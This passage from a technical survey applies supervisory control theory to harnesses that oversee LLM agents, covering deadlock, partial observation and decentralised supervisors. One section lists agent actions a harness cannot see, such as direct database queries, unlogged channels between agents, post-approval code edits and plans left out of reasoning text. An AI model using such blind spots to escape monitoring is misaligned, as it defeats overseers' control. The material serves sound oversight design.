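| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0.0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 episodes. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 acting simultaneously runs from 11.2% to 46.9%, so its result is not clearly different from random choice.

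Hasan and BusiReddyGari also use "deadlock" more broadly than supervisory control theory does. They count one as soon as every fork is taken and nobody holds two, or when an episode runs out of time. In both cases a philosopher could still put down a fork, so neither is a deadlock in the theory's sense. When the philosophers acted one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5's failures were episodes that could still have been completed but never were. In the episodes that hit the time limit, the philosophers mostly alternated between waiting and trying to grab forks they could not get, and none of them released one.

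Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest deadlock rate. One round of messages before each action barely lowered the rate, to 86.7%. Three rounds lowered it to 0.0% but required four to five times as many model calls. With five rounds, the rate was 5.0%. Showing the model its last few steps made no detectable difference.

Changing the prompt was simpler. A prompt that left out the goal produced deadlock in every episode, while one that asked each philosopher to predict its neighbours' moves cut the rate to 5.0%. Two other prompts eliminated deadlock in the episodes tested. One told philosophers to sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork. The other told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, which makes a circle of waiting impossible if everyone obeys. This last prompt produced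 the most meals of any five-agent condition, but also the least equal distribution of them.

Larger groups also deadlocked less often. With ten philosophers and the original prompt, the rate fell to 10.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 16.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. A deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, decides whether a model deadlocks. The protocol clearly matters a great deal, but that conclusion is too strong. Under the same protocol, the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90%, and the tests of prompts and longer discussions used only one model. Observing no deadlocks in 20 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

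A supervisor could prevent the deadlock regardless of the prompt. If the harness handled the grabs one at a time, it would only have to refuse any grab that would leave every philosopher with exactly one fork. However, the supervisor could not make a philosopher that keeps waiting pick up a fork.

### Programs that cannot deadlock by construction

An alternative is to generate the agents' coordination code from a plan in a way that makes deadlock impossible. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) do this in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. A message sequence chart, a notation from telecommunications, has a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. They treat model calls, tool calls and human decisions as black boxes, and a single named participant decides each branch or loop. Software then translates the plan into a separate program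 for each participant, a step called *projection*.

In one of their examples, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and an executor, and the two work at the same time. An orchestrator needs both the critique and the result, and the plan has it receive the critique first. If it processed messages as they arrived, it might take the result first and get stuck. Projection adds a message from the planner telling the orchestrator whether a review is coming, so that the orchestrator can wait for it.

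Bollig and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that any partial run of the generated programs can be extended to a complete one. This guarantee has the same form as nonblocking, and it has similar limits. They assume that every loop ends, and they do not guarantee that a model call returns or that every participant gets its turn. The proof also does not cover file locks that agents take inside their black boxes. To cover the two-file example, the plan would have to include the handover, for instance by having agent 1 message agent 2 when both files are free.

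The two approaches require different knowledge in advance. To compute a supervisor, engineers need a model of everything the agents might do, a list of the events the harness can refuse, and a definition of a finished task. They don't need to know which steps the agents will choose, but the harness must watch every event at run time. To write a chart, engineers need the procedure itself, including every message and who makes each decision. Projection then generates the programs without searching through combined states, and their total size grows at most in proportion to the plan's length times the number of participants. Charts therefore suit a known procedure, such as a review before a release, while a supervisor suits agents that work out their own steps.

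A language model can also write the plan at run time, and the software checks it before projecting it. Bollig and colleagues tried this with small arithmetic problems, running each model ten times. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never produced a valid plan. GPT-4.1 produced one on its first attempt in every run. All ten of its plans ran to completion, but only six gave the right answer. The other four misapplied a rule about division by zero, an error that a check on coordination cannot detect.

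## Supervising with an incomplete view of events

The supervisors described so far observe every event as it happens, but a harness often cannot. Suppose the reviewer agent runs on its own server and takes drafts straight from the queue. The harness can still prevent a review from starting by withholding the reviewer's access to the queue, but it cannot detect when a review starts. The event s2 is now controllable but *unobservable*. The other three events remain *observable*, including f1 and f2, which the harness cannot refuse.

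### Projections and state estimates

The *projection* P describes what the supervisor observes. It erases the unobservable events from a string and keeps the others in order:

- P(ε) = ε;
- P(wσ) = P(w)σ if σ is observable, and P(wσ) = P(w) if it is not.

With s2 hidden, P(s1 f1 s2 f2) is s1 f1 f2. Two strings *look alike* if they have the same projection. The supervisor's decision now depends only on P(w), so the supervisor must allow the same events after any two histories that look alike. It can change its decision only when an observable event occurs. Lima also assumes that the new decision takes effect before any further unobservable event can happen.

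*On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) uses a more general function, a *mask*, which can also give two different events the same label. A harness that records every outgoing email as "send message" applies such a mask.

The supervisor can still work out which states are possible. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, define its *state estimate* as the set of states that the supervised plant could have reached, given the observations so far. A supervisor can keep the estimate up to date as follows:

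1. Begin with the initial state alone.
2. Decide which events to allow.
3. Add every state that the plant could reach from the estimate through allowed unobservable events.
4. When an observable event occurs, replace each state in the estimate with the state that the event leads to, and drop any state in which the event was impossible. Return to step 2.

The estimate therefore depends on the supervisor's own decisions. For example, as long as the harness refuses s2, the estimate excludes every state in which a review has started.

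### Which specifications a supervisor can enforce

A partial view causes trouble only when two histories look alike but require different decisions. A specification K is *observable* if this never happens. Formally, for all strings w and w′ in K̄ with P(w) = P(w′), and every controllable event σ:

- if wσ belongs to K̄ and w′σ belongs to L, then w′σ belongs to K̄.

If a controllable event σ is legal after one history, it must be legal after every permitted history that looks the same to the supervisor, unless the plant cannot produce σ after that history. Uncontrollable events don't need this test because controllability already covers them.

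Feng Lin and Wonham published the existence theorem in 1988. For a nonempty, prefix-closed K inside L, a supervisor with this partial view can make L_f equal to K if and only if K is controllable and observable.

Observability is necessary. Suppose a supervisor achieves L_f = K, and σ is legal after w. The supervisor must allow σ after w, so it must also allow σ after any lookalike w′. If the plant can produce σ after w′, then w′σ is in L_f and therefore in K.

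For the other direction, let the supervisor allow every uncontrollable event and each controllable event that is legal after at least one permitted history matching the observations. Observability guarantees that such a controllable event is legal after every matching history that it can follow. The supervised plant therefore stays within K and can still complete every legal run.

### A review that starts unseen

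With full observation, the best supervisor for the queue disables s1 after s1 f1 and allows it after s1 f1 s2. If s2 is hidden, the supervisor can't distinguish these two histories. Its language is therefore not observable, and the harness needs a stricter supervisor.

Any safe supervisor must refuse s1 after observing s1 f1, because the slot may still be full. It must also refuse s2 whenever it knows that the queue is empty. The best supervisor refuses nothing else:

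| Observed in the current round | Possible states | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | both agents idle, queue empty | allowed | refused |
| s1 | writer busy, reviewer idle, queue empty | impossible | refused |
| s1 f1 | both idle, queue full; or writer idle, reviewer busy, queue empty | refused | allowed |

When f2 occurs, the supervisor can infer that the reviewer has taken and finished the draft, and a new round begins. The supervised system visits four states, compared with six under full observation. It never reaches the state where both agents are busy or the one where a finished draft waits while the reviewer reads another. If drafting and reviewing each take an hour, the agents complete one draft every two hours instead of the one per hour possible under full observation.

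For Lima's timing assumption to hold, the harness must withdraw the reviewer's access as soon as f2 occurs. Otherwise, the reviewer may try to start another review when the queue is empty. A single-use access token would avoid this race. Logging each time the reviewer takes a draft would make s2 observable again and restore the two missing states.

### Why there may be no best supervisor

The queue still has a single best supervisor, but some specifications do not. Lima shows why with the earlier example of two database transactions, in which whichever transaction performs its *a* operation first must also perform its *b* operation first. This time the supervisor can refuse every operation but cannot observe a₂.

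One safe supervisor makes transaction 2 finish before transaction 1 starts. Another makes transaction 1 go first, and after a₁ it allows b₁ and a₂ in either order. No safe supervisor can permit the runs of both, so the designers have to choose which transaction goes first. A supervisor that did would have to allow both a₁ and a₂ at the start. Since it cannot observe a₂, it would still allow a₁ after a₂ had happened. It would also have to allow b₁ after observing a₁, because the second supervisor permits the run a₁ b₁. The plant could then produce a₂ a₁ b₁, which is illegal.

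The union of two observable languages need not be observable. Controllability is preserved under unions because it concerns one history at a time, but observability compares two histories, and in a union one may come from each language. Testing each language separately misses such pairs, because each test considers only that language's own histories. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call the test "myopic" for this reason.

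Designers can settle for a supervisor that no other safe supervisor strictly improves on, even if several such supervisors exist. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) credits Yin and Lafortune with solving this problem for nonblocking supervisors. Designers can also replace observability with a stronger property that, unlike observability, is preserved under unions.

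### Normality

The older of two such properties is *normality*, which Miao, Komenda and colleagues (2026), in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, call "the property of choice in synthesis". A specification K is normal if

- K̄ = P⁻¹(P(K̄)) ∩ L,

where P⁻¹(P(K̄)) is the set of all strings that look like some string in K̄. So if K̄ contains a run, it must also contain every run of the plant that looks the same. An observer who knows only the projection can then always tell whether the plant is still inside K̄. Every normal language is observable, and unions of normal languages are normal, so every specification has a largest normal sublanguage. It also has a largest one that is both normal and controllable.

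Under normality, the supervisor cannot disable any event it cannot observe. If w is in K̄ and σ is unobservable, w and wσ look the same to the supervisor, so K̄ must also contain wσ if the plant can produce σ after w.

The largest normal sublanguage of the queue rule is empty, even though a useful supervisor exists. The plant consists of only the two agents, and the reviewer can start at any time, including at the beginning. The string s2 looks like the empty string ε, so any normal language whose closure contains ε must also permit s2. But s2 starts a review of an empty queue, which is illegal.

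The result depends on how the designers model the plant. If the queue software prevented drafts from being taken from an empty queue, the designers could include that constraint in the plant model, and the supervisor would never need to disable s2. The four-state behaviour would then be normal.

Komenda and Masopust (2023) note in *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* that normality and observability coincide if the supervisor observes every event that it can refuse. Requiring normality then adds no restriction beyond observability, so a single best supervisor exists again. Lima explains that controllability already covers the unobservable events in this case, since all of them are uncontrollable.

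### Relative observability

Cai, Zhang and Wonham introduced *relative observability* for systems in which the supervisor must refuse some events that it can't observe. The designers choose a fixed *ambient language* C̄, which contains K̄ and lies inside L. The test then compares each history in K̄ with every lookalike in C̄, including those outside K̄:

- if wσ belongs to K̄, w′ belongs to C̄ and looks like w, and w′σ belongs to L, then w′σ belongs to K̄.

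A second condition applies the same principle to completed runs. Because C̄ stays the same whichever part of the specification is being tested, any union of languages with the property also has it. If wσ belongs to the closure of a union, it belongs to the closure of one of the languages in it. That language has the property, so its closure contains w′σ, and so does the closure of the union.

If C̄ is the whole of L, the test includes lookalikes that no safe supervisor would allow. For the queue, the run s2 s1 would then rule out s1 at the start, and the only remaining supervisor would never let work begin. Cai and colleagues instead suggest using the best behaviour under full observation as C̄. For the queue, this gives exactly the four-state supervisor.

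In one of their examples, two vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections and must never share a section. When the first vehicle is in section 3, their supervisor lets the second leave the station and holds it in section 1 by blocking its next move. No sensor reports that move, and the normal supervisor cannot block it, so it keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first reaches the end of the line.

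They also tested the two properties on a factory with five automated vehicles, whose supervisor has 4,406 states under full observation. They then made some controllable events unobservable. The table gives the number of states in the resulting supervisors, a rough indication of how much behaviour remains. The first digit of each event's number identifies the vehicle.

| Unobservable events | Relatively observable supervisor | Normal supervisor |
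|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4,406 | 3,516 |
| 21 | 4,348 | 0 |
| 31, 43 | 4,215 | 1,485 |
| 41, 51 | 3,854 | 0 |
| 11, 31, 41 | 163 | 0 |
| 13, 23, 31, 33, 41, 43, 51, 53 | 579 | 0 |

Hiding only event 21 leaves no normal supervisor, while the relatively observable one loses only 58 states. The last two rows also show that some events are much more important to observe than others. With events 31 and 41 hidden in both rows, also hiding event 11, in which vehicle 1 enters a shared zone, does more damage than also hiding six other events. Engineers can run this comparison before they decide which sensors or logs to pay for.

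### What partial observation costs

Computing a supervisor takes polynomial time under full observation, but under partial observation only some of the work can be done in polynomial time. Tsitsiklis found a polynomial-time test for whether a supervisor can enforce a given language exactly. The test runs two copies of the specification alongside the plant and searches for two histories that look the same to the supervisor but require different decisions about the same event.

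But even when the test succeeds, the supervisor may need far more states than the plant. Tsitsiklis constructed a plant whose first event, which is unobservable, selects one of n positions and a value for it, 0 or 1. The plant then displays n bits, with the selected value in the selected position. An observable event then reveals the position, and the supervisor must allow only the final event that matches the selected value. Since any position could be the selected one, the supervisor has to remember all n bits. The number of states in the plant grows in proportion to n², but every correct supervisor needs at least 2ⁿ. When n is 30, the plant has roughly 2,000 states and the supervisor needs more than a billion.

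A harness could not store a decision table of that size, but it could instead store only the current state estimate, which takes at most one bit per state of the combined model, and update it after each observation. This works when the designers already have an observable and controllable language to enforce.

Finding such a language is harder. Suppose the designers specify which runs the supervisor must permit and which it may permit. Tsitsiklis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide whether a suitable supervisor exists, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even with no other rules to enforce, deciding whether a supervisor can avoid deadlock is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

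These results, published in a journal in 1989, still set the limits. *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) showed that the minimum-and-maximum problem is no easier when the supervisor must also be nonblocking, and extended the results to several supervisors with different views. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) presents a new synthesis algorithm that takes exponential time, which the paper describes as apparently unavoidable. Miao and colleagues proved that two conditions used in hierarchical control are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can check either of them in every case.

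The 2013 algorithm for relative observability also takes exponential time in the worst case. *Characterizations and Effective Computation of Supremal Relatively Observable Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) gives a second method, which repeatedly shrinks the specification until it stops changing, much like the method for controllability.

The 2013 algorithm runs in polynomial time if the projection is an *observer*. This means that if two histories look the same and the task can be completed after one of them with some sequence of future observations, it can also be completed after the other with the same sequence. Engineers can check this condition in polynomial time too and, if it fails, make more events observable until it holds.

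### What a harness can observe of an AI agent

A harness around language-model agents observes what passes through it, and little else.

| What happens | What the harness observes |
|---|---|
| An agent proposes a tool call, message or memory write | The proposal, reduced to the kinds of event in the model |
| A tool returns a result | The result, as the tool reports it |
| A person approves or rejects a request | The decision, but not how carefully the person considered it |
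| The model computes its next step | Nothing, except any reasoning text it writes |
| The agent has an intention behind a call | Nothing |
| A call changes something on an outside service | Only what the result, or a later query, reports |
| Agents communicate through a channel that nobody logs | Nothing |

The result in the first row is useful to designers because a harness can refuse only the tool calls that pass through it, and it observes those calls. If every controllable event is observed in this way, normality and observability coincide, and a single best supervisor exists.

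Standing permissions are an exception to this pattern. If a harness gives an agent a database password and the agent connects to the database directly, the harness can revoke the password but does not observe the individual queries. These queries are like the reviewer's s2. Similarly, a script may perform dozens of actions that the harness records as a single call. Designers can avoid both problems by sending each action through the harness separately, but this adds more calls to check and slows the agent.

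A supervisor doesn't need to observe everything. Observability requires only that if two sequences of events look the same to the supervisor, the same decision is right for both. To enforce "deploy only after an approval", the harness has to observe approvals and deployments, but not the agent's reasons for wanting to deploy.

The rule "deploy only the code that the person approved" is harder to enforce. If the agent can change the code on an outside server after the approval, the history looks the same to the harness whether or not the agent did so. The harness must then either refuse deployment in both cases or risk allowing unapproved code. The designers could solve this by having the deployment service compare the code's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version and report the result to the harness, so that the two histories look different.

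The same reasoning applies to messages between agents. If two agents can share a confidential file through an unlogged channel, the harness cannot determine whether the second agent has it. To guarantee that the file never leaves the company, the harness would have to treat the second agent as having the file from the moment the first agent could have shared it. It can do this only if the designers included the unlogged channel in the plant model, because a state estimate accounts only for hidden events that are in the model.

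### Reasoning text as a sensor

Many language models write out reasoning before they act. If the harness can read this text, designers might use it to detect events that are otherwise hidden. A second model could read each passage and report an event such as *plans to skip the tests*, which the supervisor would treat like any other observable event.

The existence theorem assumes that an observable event produces an observation every time it occurs. If the reasoning leaves out the plan, or the second model misses it, the supervisor's estimate will exclude the agent's actual state, and the supervisor may allow a call that it should refuse. False alarms make the supervisor refuse legal calls, which may prevent the agents from finishing.

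The evidence does not support treating reasoning text as a fully reliable sensor. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models questions with hints and examined the cases in which the models used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors caught more misbehaviour when they had access to reasoning than when they saw only actions, but that most of the leading models they tested were not perfectly monitorable.

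An accurate model of such a sensor would therefore include the possibility that the agent forms the plan and the sensor doesn't report it. The supervisor can't distinguish that history from one in which there was never a plan. If a call is safe only when there is no plan, a supervisor that guarantees safety must refuse the call even when the sensor reports nothing. Designers can still respond to an alarm by refusing more calls or asking a person to look, which may prevent many failures. But if they let the call proceed because the sensor reports nothing, safety depends on how often the sensor misses a plan, and the theorem no longer guarantees it.

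## Several supervisors with different views

One harness may be able to observe an event that another cannot. For example, the reviewer's server records every review it starts, and it could run its own supervisor. In *decentralised control*, several supervisors act on the same plant, and each can observe only some events and refuse only some events. An event is then controllable if at least one supervisor can refuse it.

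The supervisors enforce one specification together, so a supervisor may have to respond to a problem that only another can observe. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (Komenda and Masopust, 2015) gives the example of a road network with a blocked tunnel. The supervisors of the streets leading to the tunnel must close those streets, even though their sensors show nothing wrong.

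### One supervisor for each agent

Suppose the writer and the reviewer each have their own supervisor. The writer's supervisor observes s1 and f1 and can refuse s1. The reviewer's supervisor observes s2 and f2 and can refuse s2.

The queue starts empty, so the reviewer's supervisor must refuse s2. It observes only the reviewer, which cannot start while s2 is refused, so it never observes an event and must refuse s2 forever. If the writer's supervisor allows s1, a draft will enter the queue and stay there, and the task can never be completed. The only safe and nonblocking pair of supervisors therefore refuses everything.

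Now suppose the reviewer's supervisor also receives a report each time f1 occurs. It can then allow s2 when a draft arrives, so the agents can complete and review one draft. But the writer's supervisor cannot detect whether the reviewer has taken that draft, so it must disable s1 after the first draft, because a second might arrive while the slot is still full.

If the writer's supervisor also receives reports of s2, both supervisors can track the queue. One refuses s1 when the queue is full, and the other refuses s2 when the queue is empty. Together they produce the same six-state behaviour as a single supervisor that observes everything.

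| Reports to the writer's supervisor | Reports to the reviewer's supervisor | Best safe and nonblocking behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | No work starts |
| s2 | none | No work starts |
| none | f1 | One draft, then no more work |
| f2 | f1 | One draft at a time, without end (four states) |
| s2 | f1 | The next draft can overlap with the review (six states) |

The reviewer's supervisor never needs to observe s1, and in the last row the writer's supervisor never needs to observe f2.

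### Co-observability

The general condition extends observability to several supervisors. Let P_i be the projection that erases the events supervisor i cannot observe. A specification K is *co-observable* if it meets this condition:

- for every string w in K̄ and every controllable event σ, if wσ belongs to L but not to K̄, then some supervisor i that can refuse σ has no history w′ in K̄ for which P_i(w′) = P_i(w) and w′σ belongs to K̄.

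In other words, whenever a controllable event would be illegal, at least one supervisor that can refuse it has enough information to know it is illegal. It can be a different supervisor each time.

Rudie and Wonham (1992) gave the corresponding existence theorem in *Think globally, act locally*. For a nonempty, prefix-closed K inside L, supervisors with the given views can make the supervised language equal to K if and only if K is controllable and co-observable. The theorem assumes that an event occurs only if every supervisor that can refuse it allows it. The paper also covers nonblocking supervision of specifications that are not prefix-closed. For these, co-observability also requires at least one supervisor to be able to tell whether an ambiguous run counts as a completed task.

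The proof extends the one for a single supervisor. Suppose an event is illegal after some history, but to each supervisor that can refuse it, that history looks the same as another after which the event is legal. None of them can then refuse the event when it is illegal without also refusing it when it is legal, so co-observability is necessary.

If K is co-observable, each supervisor can allow an event whenever that event is legal after at least one permitted history that matches the supervisor's observations. No supervisor then blocks a legal event, and co-observability guarantees that at least one supervisor blocks each illegal controllable event.

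If no two supervisors can refuse the same event, co-observability reduces to ordinary observability for each supervisor and the events it controls, as noted in lecture slides by Schmidt. The queue meets this condition. Without reports, the reviewer's supervisor cannot distinguish the empty string, after which s2 is illegal, from s1 f1, after which s2 is legal. No other supervisor can refuse s2, so the specification is not co-observable.

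Like observability, co-observability can be lost when designers combine two languages, so there may be no single best set of supervisors. Suppose the two coding agents that both need files A and B each have their own supervisor, and neither supervisor observes the other agent. The designers can let agent 1 work and always refuse agent 2, or do the reverse. Each policy permits runs that the other excludes. No safe and nonblocking policy permits both agents to work, because they may deadlock if both supervisors allow their agents to start.

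### Combining the supervisors' decisions

When several supervisors can refuse the same event, the system needs a rule for combining their decisions. *Do What You Know* (2021) credits Prosser and colleagues with naming this a *fusion rule* in 1997. The theorem above uses the *conjunctive* rule, under which an event needs permission from every supervisor that can refuse it. An unsure supervisor allows the event and relies on another to refuse it if necessary.

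This rule suits an event that must satisfy several conditions. Suppose deployment is legal only after the tests have passed and a person has approved the release. One supervisor observes the tests and the other observes approvals. If either condition is unmet, the supervisor that observes it can disable *deploy*.

Under the *disjunctive* rule, permission from one supervisor is enough, and a supervisor that is unsure refuses. Suppose rolling back a release is legal if the service has failed in Europe or in the United States, and each supervisor observes one region. A supervisor that observes a failure can allow the rollback without consulting the other. The conjunctive rule would not work here, because a supervisor that saw no failure would have to allow the rollback in case the other region had failed. If neither region had failed, both supervisors would allow an illegal rollback.

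The disjunctive rule has its own version of co-observability, which requires that whenever a shared event is legal, at least one supervisor can be certain that it is legal. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2016) notes that neither version implies the other. Yoo and Lafortune showed in 2002 that designers can choose a rule for each event instead of one for the whole system. The release system could use the conjunctive rule for *deploy* and the disjunctive rule for *roll back*.

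### Supervisors that reason about each other's uncertainty

For some specifications, neither rule works. Suppose two supervisors can refuse *publish*, and both observe whether the company is operating normally or in a release freeze. In normal operation, publishing is legal unless a lawyer or an engineer objects. In a freeze, it is illegal unless one of them grants an exemption. Supervisor 1 observes only the lawyer's decisions, and supervisor 2 only the engineer's.

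The conjunctive rule fails during a freeze. If nobody has granted an exemption, both supervisors still allow publication, because neither can rule out that the other has observed one. The disjunctive rule fails in normal operation, when both supervisors refuse publication even if nobody has objected, because neither can be certain of that.

*Inference-based* control solves this by having each supervisor attach an *ambiguity level* to its decision. Level 0 means that the supervisor is certain. A supervisor can make a decision at level N if, in every case where the decision would be wrong, another supervisor could make the right one at level N − 1 or lower. The decision with the lowest level takes effect. The publishing rule has the same structure as an example that Takai and Kumar (2024), in *Nonexistence of Upper Bound to Inferencing Level in Decentralized Discrete Event Control*, use to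 show why the extra level helps:

| Situation | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, no objection | allow, level 1 | allow, level 1 | allowed |
| Normal operation, lawyer objects | refuse, level 0 | allow, level 1 | refused |
| Freeze, no exemption | refuse, level 1 | refuse, level 1 | refused |
| Freeze, lawyer grants an exemption | allow, level 0 | refuse, level 1 | allowed |

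In the second row, supervisor 2 is wrong, but supervisor 1 overrules it because supervisor 1 has observed the objection. Supervisor 2 could safely decide at level 1 because it knew that supervisor 1 would overrule it if it was wrong.

Inference can continue through further levels, with supervisors reasoning about what others can infer about them. Takai and Kumar proved that for every N, some specification can be enforced with N + 1 levels but not with N, even when the plant is the same small automaton for every N. Since no fixed number of levels is enough for every specification, designers have to set a limit based on the computing power they have.

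Alternatively, each supervisor can send its state estimate, and the fusion rule keeps only the states that appear in every estimate. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) reports that this *intersection-based* approach and inference-based control can each enforce some specifications that the other cannot. Each decision requires a longer message, because a state estimate contains more information than a vote to allow or refuse.

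### What the supervisors need to tell each other

The queue's supervisors have to report events to each other. Sending their decisions to a fusion rule does not help, because any given start event can be refused by only one supervisor. A report is useful if it lets a supervisor distinguish two histories that would otherwise look the same but require different decisions. Reporting f1 to the reviewer's supervisor does this, but reporting s1 would not be enough, because the writer may still be working on the draft.

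Choosing the reports is harder in larger systems. Wonham and colleagues explain that communication design and control design affect each other. A report can change what a supervisor allows, which changes the events that can occur next and therefore which later reports are useful.

Komenda and Masopust avoid part of this problem by choosing the reports before they compute the supervisors. They add shared events to the local views until the specification can be divided into a part for each supervisor, and then compute each supervisor separately. Under their conditions, the result is co-observable by construction if the local supervisors do not conflict. It may be more restrictive than the best central supervisor, but they also give conditions under which it is just as permissive.

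### Late and lost messages

The analysis so far assumes that reports arrive instantly. With the queue, a late report only slows the agents down. Once f1 fills the slot, the writer's supervisor must start refusing s1, and it observes f1 directly. Once s2 empties the slot, the reviewer's supervisor must start refusing s2, and it observes s2 directly. Each supervisor needs the other's reports only to learn when it may allow an event again. Until then, it may keep refusing an event that has become legal, which is safe.

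A lost report is more serious. If the report of f1 is lost, the draft stays in the queue and both supervisors keep refusing, so the agents deadlock. If the report of s2 is lost, the reviewer finishes its draft but the writer can never start another. The supervised system has not technically blocked, because it is in a marked state, with both agents idle and the queue empty.

Resending reports until they arrive solves this problem but can create another. Suppose a second copy of an s2 report arrives after the writer has put its next draft in the queue. The writer's supervisor would treat the slot as free and let the writer start a third draft, which could arrive while the slot is full. Numbering the reports prevents this because the supervisor can then ignore the duplicate.

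Even a short delay can be dangerous when a supervisor must stop allowing an event in response to a report. Suppose the two coding agents have separate supervisors that report to each other every file their agents take or release. If the reports are instant, each supervisor can refuse its agent's first file while the other agent holds one. But if even one event can occur before a report arrives, agent 2 can take B right after agent 1 takes A, and the agents deadlock.

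The designers could fix this with a token that only one supervisor holds at a time. Only the supervisor holding the token would let its agent take a first file, and it would pass the token on only when its agent held no files. A late token would then only delay the work, although a lost one would stop both agents.

*Distributed supervisory control of discrete-event systems with communication delay* calls supervisors *delay-robust* if delays do not change the supervised system's logical behaviour. It models each channel between supervisors as a two-state automaton and computes the behaviour of the whole system with those channels included. The queue's supervisors are delay-robust, but the file supervisors without a token are not. *Distributed Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delays* (2023) also includes lost messages and measures delays in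 clock ticks.

*Decentralized Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Bounded or Unbounded Delay Communication* (Tripakis, 2004) instead measures a delay by the number of events the plant can produce before a message arrives. This number may have a fixed limit k or no limit. Tripakis showed that these cases form an infinite hierarchy, in which supervisors with a limit of k + 1 can solve only some of the problems they can solve with a limit of k. A design that works for one limit may therefore fail for a larger one, as the file supervisors do when k rises from 0 to 1.

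### What an algorithm can decide

An algorithm can help the designers with some questions but not others. In the table below, finite automata describe the plant and the specification, and each supervisor acts on its own observations under the conjunctive rule unless otherwise noted.

| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this specification co-observable? | Yes |
| Can local supervisors enforce this safety specification, if they need not be nonblocking? | Yes |
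| Are these particular finite-state supervisors safe and nonblocking? | Yes |
| Do any local supervisors exist that keep completed runs within the specification and are nonblocking? | No |
| Can two observers always tell whether a run was legal by pooling their complete records? | No |

To answer the first question for two supervisors and a prefix-closed specification, Rudie and Willems search for three histories. The second must look like the first to supervisor 1, and the third must look like the first to supervisor 2. If an event that both supervisors can refuse is illegal after the first history but legal after the other two, neither supervisor can distinguish the illegal case from a legal one, so the specification is not co-observable. If only one supervisor can refuse the event, the search needs only the first history and the one that looks the same to that supervisor.

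The search tracks the specification three times and the plant once. The queue's specification has six states and its plant has four, so the search considers at most 6 × 6 × 6 × 4 = 864 combinations. This maximum grows polynomially with the size of the models but exponentially with the number of supervisors. With ten supervisors and models of the same size, the maximum is about 1.45 billion. Yin notes that checking co-observability is PSPACE-hard in the number of supervisors, so a method that stays fast for large groups is unlikely.

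This test applies when the designers already know exactly which behaviour they want. If a specification fails it, they may still accept any useful behaviour inside the specification. Whether nonblocking local supervisors can produce such behaviour is undecidable in general, even for two supervisors, so no algorithm can give the correct answer for every plant, specification and division of events. The result goes back to work by Lamouchi and Thistle in 2000, followed by a paper by Tripakis in 2004 and Thistle's *Undecidability in Decentralized Supervision* in 2005.

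This result depends on the nonblocking requirement. Without it, the supervisors could disable every controllable event, and the designers would only need to check whether uncontrollable events alone could break the rule. The requirement forces each supervisor to leave the others a way to finish, so its best decision may depend on what another supervisor has inferred, which may in turn depend on what that supervisor expects of the first. Yin explains that this nesting often produces infinitely many possible information states, even when the plant has finitely many states.

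The last question in the table concerns a property called *joint observability*. *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (Tripakis, 2001) proved that this property is decidable for one observer and undecidable for two or more. Even if each observer has a complete record of what it could observe, the records may not show how one observer's events were ordered relative to the other's. If one company logs an approval and another logs a deployment, the combined logs do not show which came first. Reliable timestamps or a shared sequence of event numbers would supply the order.

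An algorithm would have to look for a legal run and an illegal run that look alike to both observers at once. The two runs may interleave the observers' events differently, so the legal run can get arbitrarily far ahead of the illegal run in one observer's events while lagging behind it in the other observer's events. No fixed amount of memory is always enough to track this difference. The test for co-observability avoids this problem because it can use a different lookalike history for each supervisor.

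Yin showed in 2026 that limiting messages to a single bit does not make such problems decidable. In Yin's model, two observers each send a 0 or a 1, and the fusion rule is *exclusive or* (XOR), which returns 1 only if the bits differ. The combined output must be 1 after every run in a given language and 0 after every other run. Yin proved that no algorithm can always tell whether the observers can achieve this. The proof uses the Thue word problem, an older undecidable problem that asks whether one word can become another through a given list of reversible substitutions, such as swapping *ab* for *ba*.

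Yin constructs a plant that shows each observer a word. In most runs, the two words are either the same or one substitution apart, and the correct result is 0, so the observers must send equal bits. Any two words connected by a chain of substitutions must then receive the same bit. In one special run, the first observer sees the starting word and the second sees the target word. The correct result is 1, so they must send different bits. The observers can succeed only if no chain of substitutions connects these two words. An algorithm that could always determine whether they can succeed would therefore solve the Thue word problem, which no algorithm can do.

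The same proof covers a supervisory control problem in which both supervisors can refuse one event. Designers would have little reason to use XOR for permissions, since it refuses an event when both supervisors allow it. The conjunctive and disjunctive rules are *monotone*, meaning that if one supervisor switches from refusing an event to allowing it, the combined decision never switches from allow to refuse. Yin attributes the earlier positive results to this property, and leaves open exactly which fusion rules make the problem decidable.

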